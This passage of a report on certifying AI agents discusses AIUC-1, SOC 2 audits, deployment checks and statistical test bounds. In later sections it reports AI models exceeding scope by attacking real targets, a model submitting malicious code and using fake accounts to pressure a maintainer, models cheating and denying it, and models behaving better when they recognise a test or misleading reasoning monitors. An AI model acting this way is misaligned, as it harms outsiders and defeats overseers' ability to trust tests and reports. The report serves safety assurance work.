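To repair the fault, the developer gives each refund a unique reference and has the service reject a second payment with the same reference. The testers should then repeat the four attempts and also try slow replies at other points, two simultaneous requests, and a connection that drops halfway. They should also rerun the tests that RefundDesk passed, since the repair might, for example, block a customer who is entitled to refunds on two items from one order. Meanwhile, the developer should search its live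 records for customers who have already been paid twice.

The criterion in this example is stricter than anything in D004, which does not set a pass mark. As typical evidence, myctrl.tools lists a report with the risks tested, the methods, the findings and a timetable for repairs. The wording of D004 does not require the developer to finish those repairs before AIUC issues the certificate. The tests also follow the developer's own classification of risks. A buyer should therefore read the acceptance criterion and the list of open findings before giving the certificate much weight. The retailer then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

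### Duties for the company

AIUC-1 certifies a product, but much of it concerns the product's developer. Most of the 15 Accountability requirements could appear in a management-system audit. The developer has to check its model supplier, review its internal processes every quarter, track the laws that apply to it, and prepare plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly false answers. One requirement in the Security domain covers how much the developer reveals publicly about its AI team.

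This is sensible, because somebody has to keep the controls working between tests. But RefundDesk's developer could have perfect spending limits and still fall short because nobody had written a failure plan. Auditors also check many of the 51 requirements by reading documents, so readers who see that number may overestimate how much the agent itself is tested.

A duty of this kind can leave much to judgement. Under the requirement to assign accountability, the developer has to define which changes need formal approval, and AIUC gives a 10 per cent change in test performance as an example. Suppose a small edit to RefundDesk's instructions reduces the share of correct decisions from 99 to 95 per cent. The drop is well under 10 per cent, but wrong decisions rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a month. The developer would do better to base its threshold on the error rate.

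Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the Safety and Society domains. This is clearly true of Society, where the main evidence for both requirements is the model developer's own test results, and a company that builds an agent on that model need not run any tests. The warning applies less to Safety, where three of the 12 requirements call for outside testing at least every three months.

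### Optional oversight

Several of the optional parts of AIUC-1 are controls that a buyer might assume every certified agent has:

- **Before an action:** human approval of sensitive tool calls is a supplement to D003.
- **During it:** an alert that flags high-risk outputs for human review (C007), continuing monitoring across risk categories (C008), and a way for users to pause or stop the system (C009) are all optional requirements.
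- **After it:** developers must log the system's activity, but records of the full chain of an agent's actions and protection against tampering are among the controls they may add.

The mandatory parts fill some of these gaps. Developers should cap transactions, track every tool call, and set alerts for agents that exceed their security boundaries. Their failure plans need to include immediate mitigation steps, and AIUC gives the ability to freeze the system as an example. A certified refund agent would therefore have limits and records, but it might not have a person who approves large payments or a stop button for customers or clerks.

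There is a reasonable case for leaving human oversight optional, since an agent that looks up train times doesn't need a human approver, and one that blocks stolen cards in under a second couldn't wait for one. But AIUC could make its oversight controls depend on the agent's powers, as it does with other controls. AIUC has itself advised the FSB that staff should be able to pause an agent or put it into a safe state, and that someone should test whether this works. A scheme for agents that move money should require at least this ability and a test of it.

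### Published certificates and test counts

Companies usually publish little more than the fact that they hold a certificate. In describing the testing, ElevenLabs mentions thousands of adversarial simulations, and Sensiba mentions thousands of adversarial prompts before each certificate, but neither gives an exact number or the results.

The newest certificate, AIUC-1, is especially relevant to agents that handle money. In November, BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). More certifications may follow. In October, AIUC and the American accountancy body AICPA launched a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a report on a service company's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

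Even an exact count of scenarios wouldn't show how many the agent failed, which a buyer would want to know first, or how the testers divided their effort. If they spread 2,000 scenarios evenly over six kinds of risk and three products, each product would face about 110 scenarios involving tool calls, and perhaps only a few dozen of those would involve payments.

The scenarios may also overlap. A tester can turn one false claim about a broken lamp into 500 scenarios by changing the customer's name and the price, and an agent that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. The number of scenarios also doesn't show what permissions the agent had during the test, or whether the failures led to repairs. A more useful announcement would be something like "312 attempts to obtain an unauthorised refund, using 40 different methods; four succeeded; none succeeded after repair". Even then,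 statistical analysis is needed to judge how much confidence the results justify.

### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. In the refund example, AIUC's testers might find the double payment in the week before a launch. If they call it minor, AIUC stands to gain from a certificate and an insurance policy.

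Zeltser's list leaves out a problem with the second stage, in which AIUC helps the developer close its gaps and then tests the result. ISO's rules would not let a management-system certifier do both.

Independent auditors offer some protection, and Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, not a consultant. However, the developer chooses its auditor, and AIUC decides which firms qualify. For D004, the auditor apparently has to judge a test report written by AIUC, its own accreditor. Competition among auditors won't solve this. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November, which gives developers more choice, but they may use that choice to find the least demanding firm.

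Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since the company would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. If the founders are right, the comparison is unfair in one important respect, because the agencies did not have to pay when a highly rated bond failed. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that an insurer's prices will discipline companies faster than any framework document.

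The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC would pay, which it does not appear to have published. A company that sells insurance may keep the risk, share it with others or act as an agent for insurers that carry all of it. If AIUC kept 5 per cent of the risk on a $10 million policy, a total loss would cost it $500,000. If it kept none, it would lose only commission and reputation, roughly what the rating agencies had at stake.

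AIUC's known finances suggest that it could not carry large risks alone. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* records a first funding round of $15 million in July 2025, and Neely reports that the company has raised $40 million. That sum would cover a fifth of the loss in Neely's description of the business's premise, which is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. GRC Engineer's podcast *AIUC-1*, with AIUC and Schellman, includes a segment on the Lloyd's of London insurance market, so insurers there may be carrying some of the risk. Those insurers would then have their own reasons to want strict tests, but they don't run the tests.

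Even a large stake would only give AIUC a reason to prevent the losses it insures. If RefundDesk wrongly rejects thousands of valid refund claims, the retailer saves money at its customers' expense, and probably nobody makes an insurance claim. AIUC also bears no losses from certified agents it doesn't insure. ElevenLabs describes itself as the first voice AI company to earn the certification "with AI Insurance", which suggests that some certificates come without insurance.

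None of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed, and AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence across an industry. Still, arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality website, notes that a single small company is behind the standard. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing its share of insured losses and how many applicants failed, and by letting another laboratory repeat some of its tests. Meanwhile, a buyer can ask the vendor whether AIUC's insurance covers the agent and, if so, ask to see the policy, which should name the insurers that would pay.

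## Verifying that controls operate in deployment

A tester may find that RefundDesk's limits withstand 300 attempts to break them in one week. The retailer also wants to know whether the limits worked in its own account for the rest of the year, when nobody was testing them. To find out, an assessor has to examine records of real use and check that they are complete and accurate.

The steps are the same whether the assessor works for the certifier or the retailer, and their order matters. For example, the assessor checks that the list of payments is complete before sampling from it, because a clean sample from an incomplete list means little.

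### Confirming the running configuration

The assessor first compares the running system with the scope statement. The model version appears in the provider's replies to the agent, the system prompt is on the production server, and the payment service holds the limits and permissions. The assessor should repeat the comparison on several unannounced dates, because a developer can correct the settings for a single visit.

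The assessor should attempt anything the scope statement rules out. Nobody did so in the misconfigured cybersecurity exercises that gave Anthropic's models unintended internet access. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, in which the attacks took place over seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. An engineer could have discovered the fault by trying to open a public web page from inside the exercise.

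For RefundDesk, the assessor would log in with the agent's own credentials and try to refund a test order to a different card. Asking the agent to do this is a weaker check, because if it refuses, the assessor still doesn't know whether the agent's account would have allowed the refund.

### Obtaining a complete list of actions

The assessor next needs a list of everything the agent did in the period, including requests that the payment service refused. The agent's log provides this list, but the assessor has to check it against an independent source to confirm that nothing is missing. In a product test, it may be enough to look up 50 payments from the card processor's statement in the log. For a conclusion about six months, the assessor should match the entire statement to the log, which a computer can do in minutes.

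Suppose 72 refunds on the March statement have no match in the March log. The agent issued 60 of them just before midnight on the last day of February, so they appear in February's log. It issued the other 12 within 40 minutes one evening, when the logging service had stopped. The assessor can reconstruct those 12 from the processor's records, but should also report that the agent can issue refunds while the logging service is down.

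Matching works only if the assessor can tell the agent's payments from the clerks'. This is a practical reason to give every agent a unique identity to which its actions can be traced, as AIUC recommends. If clerks sometimes borrow RefundDesk's account to help a customer quickly, nobody can tell later which refunds the agent decided.

The assessor cannot use payment records to find claims that the agent wrongly rejected, because no money moved. For these claims, the assessor can compare the log with the case numbers that the retailer's website gives customers when they submit a claim.

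Assessors can also miss part of the population by defining it too narrowly. When Anthropic first looked for incidents, it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search relied on staff's beliefs about which exercises were connected, although those beliefs were in doubt, and it left out a set of transcripts in which models also had access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, and found the fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its Claude model review the 9.2 million flagged, which turned up no other case as serious.

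### Repeating the controls' decisions

To re-perform a control, the assessor repeats the control's decision from the original data and compares the results. If the control is a fixed limit, software can do this for every payment. Suppose the assessor adds up each customer's unapproved refunds over every 30-day window and finds 31 customers above the £150 limit. One received £90 on 30 January and another £90 on 2 February. The payment service resets every customer's total on the first of the month, so it has been enforcing the limit per calendar month instead of over every 30 days. A tester who spent a week on RefundDesk in mid-January would have missed this.

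Staff approvals take longer to check because a person has to judge each one, so the assessor checks a sample, which should include rejected claims. The sample must be larger if the certificate is to state a lower error rate. For each approved refund in the sample, the assessor confirms that the approver was on the list that day and that the approval came before the payment. For every sampled claim, the assessor also looks at the customer's photograph and order and decides independently, without seeing the approver's decision. If the two decisions often differ, or if approvers regularly took four seconds, the approval step is probably not an effective control.

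### Placing test transactions

The records can't show how the controls would have handled any situations that didn't arise during the period. The assessor can create these situations with test transactions in the live system. The retailer, the developer and the card processor should agree in writing beforehand on the accounts, amounts and dates, and on who can call off the test.

For RefundDesk, the assessor might buy a few items with real cards and then make three claims:

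- The first is a genuine claim for £95, which the agent should pay.
- The second is for another £95 from the same customer a week later. It would bring the customer's total to £190, so it should go to staff.
- The third is for £105 from a different customer, and should also go to staff.

The first claim is necessary because a payment service that blocked everything would pass the other two. The claims should read like those of ordinary customers, and the approvers shouldn't know which claims are tests. The test should run on the live system even if the developer offers a separate test account, because that account may have different settings.

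### Timing the stop function

Suppose the certificate claims that no payment leaves more than 60 seconds after staff order a stop. RefundDesk usually receives only two or three requests a minute, so payments might pause for a minute by chance even if the stop had failed. The assessor should queue a batch of small test refunds before staff give the order, then check the card processor's records to see when the last one left.

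The assessor should also estimate how long staff would take to realise that they needed to stop the agent. In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) dates these actions to between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and that the institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. A stop time of one hour would have been accurate, but it would have excluded the period before discovery, when the agents had already been active for up to three days.

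### Tracing alerts to people

To test RefundDesk's alert, the assessor uses the processor's statement to list the days on which refunds passed £80,000, then looks for an alert on each. The assessor starts from the statement because a list of alerts would omit the days on which the alert failed to go off.

For every alert, the assessor finds out who saw it, when, and what that person did beyond clicking "acknowledge". Suppose there were six such days in half a year and the system sent five alerts. Duty staff investigated four of them within 20 minutes. The fifth arrived on a Sunday and nobody opened it for nine hours, by which time the £100,000 cap had stopped payments. Only the cap kept the retailer's loss within what it had planned for. The assessor should record the monitoring as having failed on two of the six days, the one with no alert and the Sunday.

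### Finding periods when a control was off

Staff often switch off a control for a good reason and forget to switch it back on. For example, the retailer might suspend the £150 customer limit during its January sale because the limit was delaying genuine refunds, and restore it 52 hours later. Screenshots from the first and last days of the period would both show the limit in place. If the assessor sampled 60 refunds spread evenly over six months, there would be a roughly even chance that none came from those 52 hours.

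The best place to look is the payment service's settings history. The number of refused requests is a second check. If the service normally records about 20 refusals a day and then records none for two days, somebody has probably turned off the limit or the logging.

A developer doesn't have to lose its certificate over a short gap. The assessor can work out which payments during the 52 hours would have broken the limit, and ask who authorised the change and whether anyone was watching. But the final report should disclose the gap, because it would be false to claim that the control worked "throughout the period".

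### Reports on a date and on a period

A SOC 2 report is an existing format for this kind of conclusion. It contains an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. It describes the auditor's tests and lists the exceptions, which are cases in which a control did not work as described.

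A Type 1 report on RefundDesk dated 31 March could confirm that the payment service had a customer limit. A Type 2 report for January to June should show the 52 hours without one if the developer included the limit in its description of the system and the auditor tested it. SOC 2 does not set a maximum refund or require a spending limit, so a buyer should check that the description covers the agent's controls. Auditors can give a favourable opinion despite some exceptions, so the list of tests is usually more informative than the opinion.

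SOC 2 reports also list controls that the company leaves to its customers, known as complementary user entity controls. RefundDesk's developer might assume that each retailer keeps the refund limits within the certified range, removes departing staff from the list of approvers and answers alerts. The developer's auditor tests none of this, so the developer's report can be entirely favourable and correct even if an approver who left the retailer in May can still approve refunds in June. An assessor of the deployment should test each listed control at the retailer.

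A report may also exclude the developer's own suppliers. If it leaves out the model provider, the retailer needs separate evidence about that provider. The period covered also ends before the buyer reads the report. Companies often fill the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that claim.

In 2026, SOC 2 drew criticism for templated reports, which use the same text for different companies. Companies that use the same compliance software will describe a standard control in much the same way, so similar wording does not prove that an auditor skipped the work. But if the reports on two companies with different products show identical tests, identical sample sizes and no exceptions, it is reasonable to doubt that anyone examined either company closely.

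A buyer can look for details that a template could not supply, such as the names of the systems tested, the number of changes or incidents in the period, and a specific exception with the company's response. The buyer can also ask who collected the evidence and who chose the auditor. A software company that prepares a client's evidence and then recommends an auditor has an interest in quick, favourable reports, as does an auditor that depends on its referrals. The same questions apply to the package that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, because testing the agent well would not make up for a careless audit of the developer's general controls.

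### Evidence that is harder to falsify

The strength of each of these checks depends on how easily someone could have altered the evidence before the assessor saw it. The table starts with the kind of evidence that is easiest to falsify.

| Evidence | How it could mislead | What it cannot show even if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Someone edits it, or captures a test account | The settings at any other moment |
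| Exported log | Someone deletes or changes entries before sending it | Events that the system never logged |
| Direct read access to the live system | The developer connects the assessor to a different environment | Past settings, unless the system keeps a history |
| Tamper-evident log | The system records something false in the first place | That the entries were complete and true when written |
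| Hardware-backed attestation | Someone compromises the hardware or its signing key | That the software is safe, or what other machines did |

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. If someone changes an old refund from £900 to £90, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the certifier. The certifier can then detect changes to any entry that was recorded before the last hash it received.

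In hardware-backed attestation, a secure component in the server hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the developer cannot extract. The assessor compares this hash with that of the certified version. A match is strong evidence that the server loaded the certified program. But if the refund limit is in a database that the hash does not cover, somebody could raise it from £100 to £5,000 and the hashes would still match. The model runs on the provider's machines, so it would need its own attestation.

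For RefundDesk, ordinary methods probably give an assessor most of what they need. The assessor can use direct read access to the payment service and a statement obtained from the card processor to check the settings and payments without relying on the developer's copies. The processor also has no obvious reason to hide a bad refund. Tamper-evident logs are more valuable when no outside company keeps its own record, for example when an agent edits customers' addresses. They also help if the agent might alter the log.

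### Execution records and stated reasoning

An execution record is a log of what the system received, which tools it called and with what parameters, which checks it passed or failed, and what resulted. AIUC would add the material the agent retrieved, the identity and permissions it used, and any human approvals or overrides. It urged the FSB to prefer these records to logs of a model's reasoning, the text that many models write while working through a task. The FSB's draft recommends recording reasoning in several places, although one of its annexes warns that a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps it took.

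Suppose RefundDesk pays a customer £90 and writes in its reasoning that a manager approved the refund. The execution record shows that the agent received a photograph with a caption mentioning a manager, then called the payment tool without trying to look up an approval. The assessor can confirm each of those events in another system, but the agent's statement about the manager is only an assertion, which the record contradicts.

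Anthropic's incidents show how a developer can go wrong by trusting what a model writes. In July, the company reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The models had often written that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

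Stated reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

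Asking the model afterwards is not a dependable alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that AISI found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Reasoning is still worth keeping where privacy rules allow. AISI's researchers say they could not have understood the July incident without it. An assessor should treat it like an interview with an employee, as a source of leads to check against records.

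### Replays of the July incident

AISI had deliberately enabled internet access before its July incident, unlike in Anthropic's four incidents, where it had been left on by accident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute normally enabled access at the time, and it had also switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm.

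In this incident, AISI also relied, in effect, on the models' alignment training as a control without testing whether it worked in those conditions. It had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, and Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with that training.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident at AISI with simulated tools to find out why Mythos 5 attacked. During a long task, a model carries forward a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue. They also asked the model directly about the situation.

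After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked.

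For a certifier, this gap between answers and actions is at least as important as the attack rate. If a certifier tested RefundDesk by asking whether it may refund an order twice, the agent could answer correctly every time and still pay twice when a customer argues long enough.

The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Each gave the model a permitted target and an opportunity to attack somebody else.

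| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
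| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical difficulties, so a more capable version might go ahead. A certificate that reported only the rates would make the two models look equally safe.

### Better behaviour or recognition of the test

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 on these scenarios. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic's analysis of the July incident also found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that the newer ones were much less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

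Anthropic has some experimental support for its explanation. It reported in its September assessment that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation held out from that training. In a replay based on one of Anthropic's own four incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table because AISI used a different scenario. Anthropic was cautious about this result because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

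AISI's doubt rests on what the models wrote while working. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models differed from Mythos 5 in both training and suspicion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

Recognising a simulation may also lead a model to attack more often than it would in real use, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the 32 per cent in the table could be too high. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models claim to be in a simulation even when they are not.

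Counting only the cases where a model writes that it suspects a test will probably miss some. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found signs of suspicion that it had not written down in about 29 per cent of transcripts.

Both explanations could be true, and training may well have improved the models. But a certificate covers how a system behaves when nobody is testing it, so the certifier should not credit the developer with the whole improvement until someone has ruled out that the models recognized the test. Carmakers have built engines that ran cleanly only under test conditions, which shows how far test results can differ from performance in ordinary use.

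### Certifying on test results

Recognition matters most for claims about the model's own restraint. The payment service enforces RefundDesk's limits whatever the model believes, so a certifier can rely much more heavily on tests of those limits than on tests of how the model responds to a lying customer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly states, about AISI's own work, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

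Some claims do depend on the model, such as the share of valid claims it accepts. For these, the certifier should report, alongside the score, how often the model appeared to recognise the test and how the testers checked for this. Hiding test claims among real ones helps because it gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, go further, arguing for less reliance on pre-release tests and more on live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

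RefundDesk's payment service already logs every forbidden payment that the agent requests, which provides evidence from live use. In the original test, the agent made such a request in 40 of 300 attempts. Suppose a new model does so in only three attempts in the same test, but in live use it makes 48 such requests per 100,000 claims, compared with 50 for the old model. Fraudsters may have changed their methods, or the new model may be recognising the testers. The assessor can investigate by running both models on the same sample of real claims, with payments disabled and nothing in the instructions to suggest a test.

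## How much testing supports a claim

Suppose RefundDesk cannot tell test claims from real ones and decides 900 test claims without a mistake. It may still make mistakes too rare to appear in 900 tests. A tester can calculate how common those mistakes could be, and the certificate should state that figure alongside the number of tests.

### The bound after a clean run

An agent that wrongly decides 1 per cent of claims has about a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 right in a row, so a run of 100 without an error is weak evidence against a failure rate of 1 per cent. Its chance of getting 300 right in a row is about 5 per cent.

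An agent with failure rate p passes all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. If the agent passes every test, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below this value.

The short version is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. If none of 100 patients had a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent.

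For RefundDesk, which handles 100,000 requests a month, the rule gives these limits:

| Clean independent tests | Failure rate could be up to | Wrong decisions a month could be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 333 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The last column shows the highest number of monthly mistakes that the retailer cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence. After passing all 900 tests, RefundDesk may make no mistakes at all, but it could also make as many as 333 a month. Even higher numbers remain possible, because an agent with a failure rate of 0.33 per cent would pass all 900 tests about one time in 20.

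Only tests of the failure named in the certificate count towards the bound. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests for its AIUC-1 certificate, but these covered several kinds of risk. If only 150 of RefundDesk's 900 tests used false claims, the agent could still be paying up to 2 per cent of false claims.

### Blocked attacks and sampled approvals

The same formula works for a single control. If testers make 60 attempts to get past the refund limit and the payment service blocks them all, up to 4.9 per cent of such attempts could still succeed. This rate applies only to attacks like the testers' own, so the retailer can't multiply it by 100,000 ordinary requests.

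The upper bound on the success rate is higher when some attempts succeed. In RefundDesk's earlier test, four of the 300 attempts succeeded. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the AICPA's audit guide, gives an upper bound of 3.1 per cent for that result. The developer cannot simply subtract the four after repairing the fault, because the other 296 attempts were made on the old version. If the testers repeat only the four successful attempts and the service blocks them, up to 53 per cent of such attempts could still succeed. The testers would need 300 new attempts on the repaired version, all of them blocked, to bring the bound down to 1 per cent.

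An auditor who checks 25 staff approvals and finds none faulty can conclude only that fewer than 11.3 per cent of all approvals are faulty. RefundDesk sends staff about 4,000 claims a month, so up to about 450 of those decisions could be faulty.

Samples of this size are common. The federal financial audit manual from GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, calls for 45 items if the auditor expects no exceptions. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), a guide from the US housing department's inspector general, sets minimums from 25 to 65, depending on the importance of the requirement and the error rate the auditor can tolerate. FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* examined seven large British audit firms in 2023. For controls that operate many times a day, the firms used samples of 10 to 60, but the extremes only in particular circumstances.

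| Items checked, no exceptions | Bound at 90% confidence | Bound at 95% confidence | Where auditors use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6% | 25.9% | Smallest sample in the FRC review |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% | HUD OIG, lower importance |
| 45 | 5.0% | 6.4% | GAO |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% | Largest sample in the FRC review |
| 65 | 3.5% | 4.5% | HUD OIG, higher importance |

By the formula, 45 test runs without a failure give 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI policies trained by trial and error, also gives about 45 for this target.

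GAO accepts 90 per cent confidence because auditors usually have other evidence about a control, from inquiry, observation and checks on the transactions themselves. An assessor who has only the sample should require higher confidence. Financial auditors can also tolerate a 5 per cent failure rate partly because a payment that lacks a signature may still be correct. That rate is high for a control that is the only safeguard against fraud.

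Two of the British firms let their auditors accept one exception only if the auditors increase the sample from 25 items to 40. One exception in 40 gives a bound of 11.4 per cent, almost the same as no exceptions in 25. An auditor who found one exception in the original 25 and did not enlarge the sample would be accepting a bound of 17.7 per cent.

### Tests made from templates

The formula assumes that each test is independent, but variations on one story, such as the broken lamp, are not. If a tester writes 50 false claims and uses software to turn each into 100 versions, the formula should not treat them as 5,000 independent tests.

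*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual correction, which divides the number of tests by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. A correlation of 0 means that tests in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 means that they all pass or fail together. For groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. The 5,000 tests then provide roughly as much information as 459 independent tests, and the bound rises from 60 wrong decisions a month to about 650.

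Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 260 a month, well below 650 but still more than four times the figure for independent tests.

A run with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every group has the same result. The tester has to estimate it from earlier runs that included failures, or assume a value and state it. In the worst case, with a correlation of 1, the 5,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 50 independent tests, and RefundDesk could be getting 5.8 per cent of claims wrong.

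Repeating the same test creates a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude 2, which responded five times to each of 328 prompts. Anthropic reported a harmful response to four of the prompts. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience. A certificate should state whether it counts claims, runs or templates.

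### Customers and fraudsters the tests left out

Even 5,000 independent tests bound the error rate only for claims like those tested. Suppose 2 per cent of RefundDesk's real customers send a scanned receipt and none of the test claims included one. The agent could misread every scan and make 2,000 wrong decisions a month, despite its perfect test record. Drawing the test claims from live claims reduces this risk, at least until customers start sending new kinds of claims.

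Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, which is a reason to doubt that the tests represent ordinary use. The comparison did not include a collection of real attacks, so the test prompts may still resemble those.

An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test breaks the bound in the same way, and running more recognisable tests doesn't help.

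Fraudsters are a harder problem because they choose their claims. If 4.9 per cent of attacks get past a control, a fraudster who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A real fraudster would also learn from each refusal and repeat whatever worked.

Skilled testers can imitate this by adapting as they go, but then their attempts are no longer independent. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. If three experts each spend a week attacking RefundDesk and fail, the chance that a fourth would succeed could still be as high as 63 per cent under the rule for clean runs.

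This undervalues good testers. Kaur offers a better measure: how much more likely they are to break an unsafe system than an acceptable one. If a team would break 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one campaign that fails to break a system cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. In one illustrative case, Kaur calculates that an ordinary test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

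To estimate the 90 per cent, the certifier needs a system with a known weakness. RefundDesk's developer already has one, the version that paid twice when the payment service was slow. The certifier could give that version to several new teams and count how many find the fault. If most teams miss the fault, their failure to break the current version is very weak evidence that it is sound.

The design of the service also affects what failed attacks can prove. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents attempting dangerous tasks with several steps. In its example, testers try each of four steps ten times and every attempt fails. These failures support 97.5 per cent confidence that the whole task has at most a 1 per cent chance of success. That holds for up to 169 further attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for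 only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

The same calculation can apply to a fraudster who needs several steps to obtain a refund. A retailer that closes the whole case after refusing a claim can therefore get more assurance from the same tests. But this holds only if no real attempt is more likely to succeed than the attempts in the tests, whatever happened before it. That may not be true if the fraudster learns from refusals.

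### Two controls that miss the same claims

Suppose RefundDesk and its human approvers each miss 5 per cent of false claims. The two controls must fail independently for an assessor to be right to multiply these rates and certify that only 0.25 per cent of false claims get past both.

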